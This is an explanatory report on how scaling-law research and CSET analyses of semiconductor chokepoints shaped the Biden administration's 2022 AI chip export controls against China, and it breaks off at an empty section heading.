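# The compute-centric theory of AI progress among Biden national security officials

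## What scaling research had shown by 2022

The compute-centric theory of AI progress is the view that AI systems become more capable mainly because of growth in computing power, so controlling computing power gives leverage over AI progress. A small group of officials brought this view into the Biden White House in 2021. In October 2022 the administration acted on it by imposing export controls meant to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them.

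Ben Buchanan, who belonged to the group and later became a White House special adviser on AI, described the origins of the conviction in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He dated it to 2018–2020 and named two sources from 2020, a paper on "scaling laws" by researchers who later founded the AI company Anthropic and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He also granted that he could not have proved the idea in 2021. The research he named is a more reliable guide to what an informed official could have believed at the time than his account, since he was speaking five years later and thinks events have proved him right.

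### Compute, training and inference

Compute means computing power and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Language models are the clearest example of what AI developers use it for. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a passage of text. The procedure takes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next.

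During training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers, with its parameters unchanged. A developer pays for a training run once, before anyone can use the result, and pays for inference with every query.

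Both kinds of work consist mainly of vast numbers of multiplications and additions. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip that can do thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does a few at a time. An ordinary computer's central processor is designed for general use and is slow at this work. In *AI Chips* (2020), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann defined AI chips as chips that gain speed and efficiency on AI calculations by sacrificing them on other calculations. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another.

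A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, either an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, regardless of how many chips did the work or how long they took. Researchers often give this total in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations that a machine doing 10¹⁵ per second performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The total doesn't reflect how good the data or the training method is, so one run can produce a much better model than another of the same size.

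### The trend OpenAI published in 2018

In May 2018 OpenAI put a number on how fast training runs were growing. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Moore's Law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, has a doubling time of about two years. Over the period studied, two-year doubling would have multiplied compute by 7; the largest runs in fact grew by a factor of more than 300,000. (The first published version had slightly different figures, a doubling time of 3.5 months against 18 months for Moore's Law, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records.)

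The method was simple enough to check by hand. The trend ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. AlexNet was trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Multiplying two cards by 0.00158 petaflop/s each, 5.5 days, and an assumed 33% of peak speed gives about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the network's operations directly gives 0.0054. OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three, which is ample for a trend that spans five orders of magnitude.

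OpenAI named better algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress (Buchanan would later call them the AI triad). It focused on compute because compute is far easier to measure than the other two. Ease of measurement is not evidence that compute matters more than algorithms or data, and OpenAI did not claim that it does. It said that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" within many current domains. The growth in compute came partly from faster chips, but mainly from researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most notable results before 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while a large experiment in 2016 used ten to a hundred.

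So the trend was largely a trend in spending, which has limits. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. At constant prices, a $5 million bill that grew tenfold each year would reach $500 billion after five years, half of OpenAI's figure for the world's total annual hardware budget. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made the same objection within two months, arguing that experiments growing at that pace would soon cost more than anyone could pay. CSET later also called the trend unsustainable, citing hardware supply and engineering difficulty as well as cost.

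The objection turned out to be right, and sooner than OpenAI expected. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the published trend implied about ten doublings. OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last or what would happen while it did, but it had also thought it a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop in the short term. Officials who took up the theory in 2021 were therefore relying on a body of work whose most quotable number was already out of date.

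Two further details of the analysis fit poorly with how Washington later used such work. OpenAI advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming expensive, but did not mention restricting anyone's access to chips. It also listed recent advances that had needed very little compute, including the Transformer, the design used in nearly all later language models. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute.

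### The scaling laws of 2020

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported how a language model's error changes with its size, training data and compute. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

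The researchers measured how badly a model predicts text by its loss. For each token in text the model had not seen in training, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had given that token. The loss is the average of these values, measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

Plotted on logarithmic scales, the loss fell along a straight line as the models grew, and did the same for data and for compute, provided that neither of the other two was holding the model back. A straight line on such a plot is a power law. The one for compute reads

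L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days in their data. In other words, loss falls as compute to the power of about −0.05. The law assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more text.

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The table below shows the values given by the formula with the fitted constant. The last column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token.

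| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss (nats) | Share of the loss in the top row | Typical probability on the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 100% | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 79% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 71% | 15% |

With a scaling exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The returns were small, but their regularity impressed people. The trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of bending at the upper end, so a laboratory could estimate what a costly run would achieve before paying for it.

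A second result gave equal support to the idea that compute comes first. With the number of parameters held fixed, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one. If design details matter little and scale matters a lot, then competition in AI depends on who can afford scale. But Kaplan and colleagues got this result by varying the proportions of a single design, the Transformer. When they tested an older design, the LSTM, it did about as well as the Transformer at the start of a passage but worse later on. Design changes as large as the one from LSTM to Transformer are rare, and the experiments could not have shown how much the next one might improve performance.

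"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" states its limits more openly than much of what people have since built on it. It acknowledges that it has no solid theory of why the laws hold, and that without one it is hard to know when to trust them. It also shows that two of its formulas eventually contradict each other. The compute law predicts ever lower loss as compute grows, but the data law sets a floor that training would eventually reach because the datasets grow slowly. The paper estimates that the contradiction arises at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and describes that point as still many orders of magnitude away.

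Later work has continued to support scaling laws but has made more limited claims about them. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, with slopes that vary between experimental settings. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the scaling analysis for standard language models, as a baseline for a different kind of model, and again found approximate power laws in compute.

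### GPT-3 as the test case

Four months after the scaling paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion and a broadly similar design, so comparing the two came close to isolating the effect of scale, though the training text had also changed.

A short rule gives the compute. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. In training, the computer must also work backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. Hence:

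training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, its training took 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. That equals 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a machine running at a steady petaflop per second. This estimate leaves out the Transformer's attention operation, which usually adds less than 10%.

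By the same arithmetic, inference takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because running a trained model requires only the forward pass. GPT-3 would therefore have to process some 900 billion tokens, three times its training text, before inference had used as much compute as training. A popular product reaches that volume, and the chips that serve its users can also train models. OpenAI had pointed out in 2018, when inference already took up most neural-network compute, that companies had large fleets of chips they could switch to training.

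GPT-3 extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the power law. The scaling formulas published in January 2020 were expected to contradict each other at a point then described as "many orders of magnitude" away. GPT-3's compute budget came within a factor of three of that point without any visible breakdown in the trend.

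GPT-3 caught outsiders' attention because it could take on new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training. It scored 86.4% this way on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, where the best earlier system had scored 68%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it beat systems tuned for the task. Readers had trouble telling its short news articles from human ones. It did poorly on other tests. On Natural Questions, which needs finer factual knowledge, it scored 29.9%, against 44.5% for a system that could look things up. It remained weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it restored reversed words to their correct spelling 0.4% of the time.

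*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), published as the Biden administration was settling in, reports on a workshop where researchers discussed GPT-3. Participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities had come merely from enlarging it and its training data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. By early 2021, belief in scale was a respectable position among specialists that Buchanan and his colleagues could draw on.

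### Chinchilla and the division of the budget

The scaling law for compute assumes that developers divide compute well between model size and training data, and the 2020 paper got that division wrong. It advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but the training text only 1.8 times longer. Laboratories followed this advice, and from 2020 to 2022 their large models grew to 280 billion and then 530 billion parameters while the training text stayed at about 300 billion tokens.

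Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question with more than 400 training runs. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes on a fixed compute budget to find the size with the lowest loss, then repeated this for nine budgets to see how the best size changed. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, which was that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

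The earlier error came from how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment in training, was scheduled. A training run normally lowers this rate on a schedule that ends when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all runs and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this created a systematic bias toward larger models trained for fewer steps. Kaplan and colleagues also used much smaller models, many of them under 100 million parameters.

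To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects, and because it was a quarter of the size, it cost about a quarter as much to run.

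The Chinchilla result both supported and complicated the compute-centric theory. The power law still held, and a better training method made each FLOP more useful to anyone who had plenty of them. But the same number of FLOP had produced a clearly better model solely because researchers better understood how to use them, and the method was published, so developers in China could apply it immediately. Data also became more important. On the Chinchilla estimates, a model with one trillion parameters calls for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens of text, far more than any dataset then in use contained.

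The Chinchilla paper's main result rests on less evidence than its reputation suggests. The paper has only two comparable runs at full scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and it reports signs that the curve bends at high compute budgets, so even its own estimate of the optimal model size might be too large. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the estimates and confidence intervals from the paper's third method, which fits a formula to all the runs at once. The popular rule drawn from the paper, 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses. A company with many users does better to train a smaller model on more text than the rule prescribes, because it saves on inference.

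### What does not follow from the laws

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people buy or fear models for what they can do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether steady improvements in loss would carry over to useful tasks, and warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in a model's abilities. The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted, with the constants as *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* reproduces them, implies a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. That is a difference of only 3%, yet Chinchilla scored nearly eight points higher on the exam questions. Abilities also varied widely within a single model, as GPT-3 was excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. Forecasting a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, therefore requires evidence about that ability.

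Returns to each extra unit of compute diminish steeply. In the table above, going from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days takes 9 more petaflop/s-days and lowers the loss by 0.29. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more and lowers it by 0.23, so each added unit reduces the loss by less than a hundredth as much. Returns may have been even smaller near the 2022 frontier. The 2020 formula has no lower limit, but text is never wholly predictable, and the Chinchilla fit puts the minimum loss at 1.69 nats. On that fit, ten times Chinchilla's compute would cut the total loss by only about 4%, so the 11% figure applies only to one formula and one range of data. A 4% cut is not necessarily a small gain in practice because, as Kaplan's team noted, the loss that remains above the minimum may include most of what people care about.

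Rapid, steady progress therefore requires compute to grow exponentially. If a laboratory's largest run grew each year by an amount equal to its first run, it would take nine years to reach ten times the original compute and gain the first 11%, and another ninety years to gain the next. Exponential growth depends on money, factories and electric power, and the record up to 2022 was uneven. The largest model in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Google's PaLM, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about eight times GPT-3's total. That is three doublings in roughly two years, which is fast, but less than half the pace of OpenAI's 2018 trend.

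Scaling laws alone cannot predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will arrive, because time is not a variable in their equations. To estimate a date, a forecaster must also guess how fast compute will grow and which abilities a model will have at a given loss, and decide which abilities count as general intelligence. The research described here includes none of the three. The laws also describe only the training of a given kind of model, so they do not cover later gains in efficiency or models that reason at length during inference.

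### Five claims inside one theory

This report divides the argument that America should control chips because compute drives AI progress into five claims, since they rest on different evidence and some could be true while others are false.

1. Capability rises with compute. By 2022 this had good support for language models. The support was strong for loss, reasonable for average scores on tests and weak for any single ability.

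2. Compute is the input easiest to withhold. The scaling papers do not address this. OpenAI had argued that compute is the input easiest to measure, which is a different property, though a useful one for a regulator.

3. The United States and its allies can withhold it. This is a claim about who makes chips and chipmaking equipment, how well governments can enforce a ban, and how quickly China could build substitutes. No experiment on language models bears on it.

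4. An early lead compounds. Taken alone, the compute law points the other way: a rival with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only about 12% higher, and would see its own returns fall more slowly. For a lead to compound, something else has to feed it, such as AI that speeds up AI research or revenue that pays for the next run. Buchanan's defence of the policy in 2025 was more modest. A lead in compute, he told ChinaTalk, buys time, and is worth nothing if the government wastes it.

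5. Decisive capability is near. This is the belief in short timelines, that AGI or something comparably powerful will arrive within a few years. It needs all the added assumptions that turn a scaling law into a date, and of the five claims it had the least behind it in the published research of 2018–2022.

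## How CSET researchers singled out chips, 2019–2022

The scaling papers explained why a developer would want more compute. CSET researchers studied whether a government could keep compute from a rival, which those papers had not addressed. Georgetown University established the center in January 2019 to study the security effects of AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, and to provide "nonpartisan analysis", as the center describes its work in Daniels and Chang's *National Power After AI* (2021). Several of its staff later joined the Biden administration and brought their conclusions with them.

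In December 2019, CSET published a paper by Saif Khan on how the United States and its allies could keep their lead in AI chips. Khan identified photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, and some of the research behind them took place in the United States. He proposed that the three countries control exports together, so that China would have to keep importing chips for advanced AI. Khan's published case did not rest on the scaling laws, which Kaplan and colleagues published a month later. Buchanan, whose conviction did rest on them, combined the two lines of argument in what he wrote in the summer of 2020.

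### The AI triad

Buchanan, then at CSET, published *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* in August 2020 as a primer for policymakers. He summarized modern AI in 13 words: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He wrote that computer scientists had long divided AI into algorithms, data and computing power, and he offered the division as a framework for national security policy.

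Buchanan's sentence describes systems that work out their own rules from examples. He contrasted them with older expert systems, which programmers supplied with human knowledge in advance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on what grandmasters had told its makers. Machine learning instead requires examples, a procedure for learning from them, and enough processors to run the procedure.

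Buchanan used GPT-3 as an example. OpenAI's engineers had filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes of text, designed an algorithm to learn from it and run that algorithm on powerful computers for days. Buchanan attributed the result to the combination of data, algorithm and computing power, and did not treat any of the three as the most important.

Each input calls for a different kind of policy. Better algorithms come from researchers, so a government can train more people and admit skilled foreigners. Data policy covers who may collect and share information, and the privacy and bias problems that follow. Compute comes from factories, so a government can subsidize production, buy computing time for universities or stop exports. The triad does not rank the inputs, so an official with limited time and political capital still has to decide which policies to pursue first.

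### From three inputs to one

The same summer, Buchanan argued in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an article for Foreign Affairs, that policymakers had neglected compute because they saw it as a boring commodity. American politicians and marketers often compared data to oil at the time, which implied that China had an advantage because its government gathers information on a vast scale.

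Buchanan returned to GPT-3, writing that its data and algorithm had attracted most of the attention but would both have been useless without enormous computing power. That is true, but the same computers would have produced nothing of interest without the text or the Transformer design. Because GPT-3 needed all three, its need for compute does not show that compute was the most important. OpenAI's 2018 trend, which Buchanan also cited, shows how much compute developers were using but not how much of the progress it caused.

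The article is stronger on who controls each input. Buchanan thought China was doing well in data and had made notable progress in algorithms, but was far behind in compute. American companies dominated the software for designing chips, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. China still imported 84% of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the chips produced in China. China remained behind even though its planners had set out in 1977 to build a competitive chip industry within several years and the government had begun another large investment program in 2014.

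This argument is about leverage. Even if better algorithms contributed more to AI progress than compute did, compute could still be the input that America and its allies were best placed to withhold.

Buchanan's recommendations were cautious. He recommended spending more on research, making compute affordable for academics, and considering export limits on chips or the machines that make them. But he warned that limits on chips might have diminishing returns, since Chinese chipmakers could grow faster without Western competition. Limits on equipment "may therefore be the most promising approach", he wrote, because China was less likely to develop the machines on its own. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that his view had always been "maximalist", but he was talking about debates inside the White House, and he seems less certain in his 2020 article.

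### Why compute looked easiest to withhold

CSET's researchers settled on compute partly by ruling out the alternatives. In their 2020 report, Khan and Mann wrote that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for controls, and that attention therefore fell on hardware. Anyone can read a published algorithm, and a copied dataset works as well as the original, but a chip has to be manufactured and shipped, and only one laboratory can use it at a time. Sastry, Heim and Belfield later made the standard academic case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is very concentrated.

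The argument also depends on old chips being a poor substitute for new ones, since otherwise a country could make up for being behind by buying more of them. Khan and Mann argued that older AI chips have larger transistors that use much more electricity, so relying on them raises total costs at least tenfold. They concluded that work at the frontier was "virtually impossible" without the latest chips. That overstates their evidence, because a rich state can pay ten times as much for something it wants badly enough.

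Algorithms did largely circulate freely in 2022, when DeepMind published the Chinchilla method for anyone to use. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* likewise predicts that open-source work, espionage and the movement of talent will make any lead in algorithms "fleeting at best", though it also doubts the lead in hardware. But laboratories choose whether to publish, and some of what they know is hard to write down. Training a very large model means spreading it over hundreds of processors and managing the traffic between them, which takes experienced engineers. Open publication also weakens chip controls, because each published efficiency gain lets a country short of chips do more with those it has.

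Data is also hard to withhold, because much of the text used to train language models is on the public web, and China, with more than a billion people, produces plenty of data of its own. A government can guard only particular collections, such as military sensor recordings.

Controlling chips controls access to compute only if someone also monitors the rental market, because people can use chips located in another country. Khan pointed out in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) that a Chinese entity could set up a shell company in the United States and rent computing power from an American cloud provider. No chip would cross a border, so export controls would not apply. He called this a "backdoor" and suggested that providers vet large customers.

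The world's AI chips could in principle be counted, but nobody outside the industry had good figures. When two other CSET researchers, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, tried to estimate how many AI processors reached data centers each year, they had to work from Nvidia's share of all graphics processors shipped and the share of its revenue that came from data centers. They arrived at 35 million and thought the true number was probably lower, since data-center chips cost more than ordinary ones. A year earlier, Khan had proposed a remedy in which the United States and its allies would require sellers to report who bought advanced AI chips and how many, and would restrict particular buyers only if the reports gave them a reason to.

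Singleton (2025), a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies who favors controls, described smuggled chips as reaching China in small, irregular lots without warranties, unlike the steady supply that large-scale training needs. If he is right, chips can still be smuggled, but doing so is slow and expensive because they are physical goods.

The best-supported premise is that few firms can make advanced chips. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted the companies that had or planned factories able to make each generation of chips. The industry labels each generation by a transistor size in nanometers (nm), and newer generations have smaller sizes.

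| Transistor size or smaller | Year of first mass production | Chipmakers worldwide | Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 16 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | 0 |

The three firms left at 7 nm were TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Others had dropped out mainly because a state-of-the-art factory cost more than $10 billion to build, which only a company with an enormous volume of sales could recover.

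Only one of the three was American, however, and the most advanced lithography machines came from a single Dutch company, ASML, so several countries shared the leverage that this concentration gave. To act alone, the United States had to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It had used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC had complied. Khan thought the rule was powerful because no advanced factory could run without American machines. He still advised keeping it for serious cases where cooperation had failed, since it imposed on allies and was hard to enforce.

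### Control the machines, sell the chips

Khan's main proposal was to stop China from making advanced chips while continuing to sell it most of the chips it wanted.

The plan began with chipmaking machines, which account for as much as 80% of the cost of building a chip factory. China produced only about 2% of the world's supply. Khan and Flynn argued that if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refused to sell it the advanced machines, China could not build new advanced factories and would in time struggle to keep its existing ones running. Chinese companies would then have to buy their best chips from abroad. The countries that made those chips could refuse to supply the Chinese military, the surveillance agencies and other buyers they objected to, while still selling to ordinary commercial customers.

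By Khan and Flynn's figures, Chinese firms owned 15.2% of the world's chip factory capacity, or 3% after an adjustment that gave more weight to advanced production. They calculated that equipment controls would reduce the adjusted share to 0.2%. For this calculation, they assumed, rather than predicted, that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below.

By January 2021 Khan had turned the idea into a decision tree. If equipment controls failed or proved politically impossible, the allies could restrict chip-design software and licensed designs instead. Officials were reviewing license applications case by case and typically approving them. Khan preferred presumptive denial, under which they would refuse a license unless there was a special reason to grant it. He also compared cutoffs at different chip generations. A 16 nm cutoff would bar machines for making chips at 16 nm or smaller.

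| Cutoff | Cost of using the chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese market for the barred machines, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times | none |

A stricter policy would hurt China more, but it would also cost equipment makers more sales and cover machines that China was closer to building for itself. Khan and Flynn had urged a cutoff at 45 nm in 2020. A year later Khan called it the boldest option and judged 28 nm or 16 nm more likely to stay effective. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial extreme ultraviolet lithography, the kind used for the smallest transistors, and might never succeed. A Chinese company was already developing the older type of machine needed at 28 nm, though with less than a third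 of the output of the leading models.

A ban on chips has nearly the opposite effect on Chinese industry. Khan estimated that private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in state subsidies to Chinese chipmakers. If the United States and its allies stopped selling, their companies would lose revenue they needed for research, and much of that money would become available to Chinese suppliers. He warned that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American semiconductor industry.

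Khan expected equipment makers to fare better. The world would need the same number of chips wherever factories stood, so a machine that China could not buy would eventually go to a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. This prediction depends on demand moving smoothly between countries, and Khan wanted public research funds to compensate companies during the shift. Equipment was also easier to police because chipmaking machines fill rooms, damage easily and are usually installed by the seller's staff. He knew of no case in which anyone in China had diverted one to a factory barred from having it.

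CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommended the same combination of a bar on exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and targeted controls on chips. The plan aimed to keep China dependent on foreign chips while denying them to dangerous users. Under such a policy, a Chinese internet company with no military ties could have bought the best American chips and trained a language model as large as it could afford. Holding back Chinese AI as a whole would have required broader restrictions on chips, with the risks to American industry that Khan had described.

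The proposal soon had official backing. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, delivered its final report in March 2021. It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and use tax credits and other incentives to bring leading-edge factories home. It also urged the government to agree with the Netherlands and Japan on presumptive denial of export licenses for the lithography machines Khan had singled out. The Commission's agreement with CSET is weaker support for the proposal than it would be if the two had no staff in common. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Jason Matheny, who had been at CSET with Buchanan, also worked at the Commission.

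### The objection from inside CSET

In January 2022, nine months before the chip controls, Lohn and Musser (2022) published a CSET paper that shared the title of OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AI and Compute*. They concluded that the trend in OpenAI's analysis could last a few more years at most and might already have ended.

The CSET researchers started from the price of renting Google's TPUs. At the chips' top advertised speed, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450, which put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $1.65 million. They acknowledged that real processors never run at full speed and that $4.6 million was probably closer, but they used the lower price to avoid exaggerating the coming slowdown. If OpenAI's trend in training compute continued, they calculated, a model at the end of 2021 would cost over $450 million to train. By October 2022, training would cost as much as the National Ignition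 Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory, and in June 2026 it would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States.

Cheaper chips would hardly have helped. With demand for compute doubling every 3.4 months, halving its price would delay reaching any given cost by only 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser calculated that if the price halved every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. They also found limits in the supply of chips. On their generous estimate of 35 million processors a year, by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would need every processor in every data center for three years.

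The trend could not continue, and growth did slow. Doubling every 3.4 months means growth of about 11 times a year. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts later growth at about 5 times a year. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) gives an increase of 350 million times over 13 years, which works out at about 4.5 times a year. Over four years, the old trend would multiply compute by nearly 18,000, while growth of 5 times a year would multiply it by 625.

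Lohn and Musser were right that growth in compute would slow, but the slowdown weakened the compute-centric theory less than they expected. At 5 times a year, compute still doubles about every five months. They had predicted that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but the increases were still massive, if smaller. Their cost argument still applies. By the same method, with constant prices, a bill that starts at $1.65 million in 2020 and grows fivefold each year passes US GDP around the end of 2030. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown, because further growth requires new data centers and chip factories that take years to build.

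Lohn and Musser's account of past progress was close to Buchanan's. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25. Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and they judged this the larger cause of progress at the frontier. They differed from Buchanan over what to do next. They wanted the United States to train and attract more researchers, and to teach them to use compute well in addition to giving them more of it. They pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which had transformed its field after a few weeks of training on 16 TPUs.

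None of their recommendations dealt with export controls, but the paper implied that such controls would do less harm to a rival with few chips but many good engineers if progress came to depend more on skill and less on size. Musser made the connection directly in a talk the following year, which CSET announced under the title *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*. CSET warned in the announcement that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". Part of the evidence was an April 2023 CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, which suggested that talent was a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. The finding is useful for deciding how to support university research, but it has less bearing on chip controls, which aim at the few organizations that train the largest models, because a survey of the whole field mostly reaches people who do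 other work.

### CSET's funding and the dispute over it

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization founded by Dustin Moskovitz, was a major donor to CSET. Open Philanthropy is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Moskovitz was also an early funder of Anthropic.

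Critics trace American policy to this network. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo argues that the idea of governing AI through compute first spread among people working on AI safety, who wanted to keep anyone from misusing the technology. He says its supporters turned it against China in 2021 and 2022, and former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department then drove the export controls. He thinks the controls are costly for the chip industry and make international agreement on AI safety less likely. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that also traces the controls to people who had been at CSET at the same time, including Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

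CSET and the network do overlap in people and money, and some of the network's concerns appear in CSET's work. In his 2021 paper, Khan set out an "AI Governance Proposal" for monitoring sales of AI chips, partly to identify developers whose conduct might start a "race to the bottom" on safety in advanced systems. Such a race is a typical worry of the AI safety field and has little to do with the usual reasons for export controls.

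It is harder to show that the funding determined the conclusions. CSET published Lohn and Musser's case against relying on compute as well as Khan's case for controlling it. Khan recommended narrower controls than the White House adopted in October 2022, with chip sales continuing for civilian use, so the officials who came from CSET cannot simply have carried out its published advice. His argument also did not depend on a belief that AI would soon become extremely powerful. He and Flynn justified equipment controls by citing AI alongside nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, cryptography and surveillance. Buchanan similarly told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the chip controls were sound policy "independent of AGI considerations". Khan and Flynn had published the same reasons before any of the group took office.

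## How the White House adopted the theory, January 2021 to October 2022

Several CSET researchers who had argued for controls on chip technology took White House posts in 2021. By October 2022 they had a rule that went further than Khan's published advice. Outsiders know about the months in between mainly from interviews that the officials gave in 2025 and 2026, when the rise of AI had made their early interest in chips look far-sighted. The main public documents from the time are a speech, a company filing and the rule itself.

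The fullest account is *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). They interviewed 33 former Biden officials, most of them anonymous in the notes, and warn that the answers may include some self-aggrandizement. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials for *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025). The two accounts agree on most points, but the Carnegie study cites the article repeatedly and may rely on some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would provide.

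### The officials and their posts

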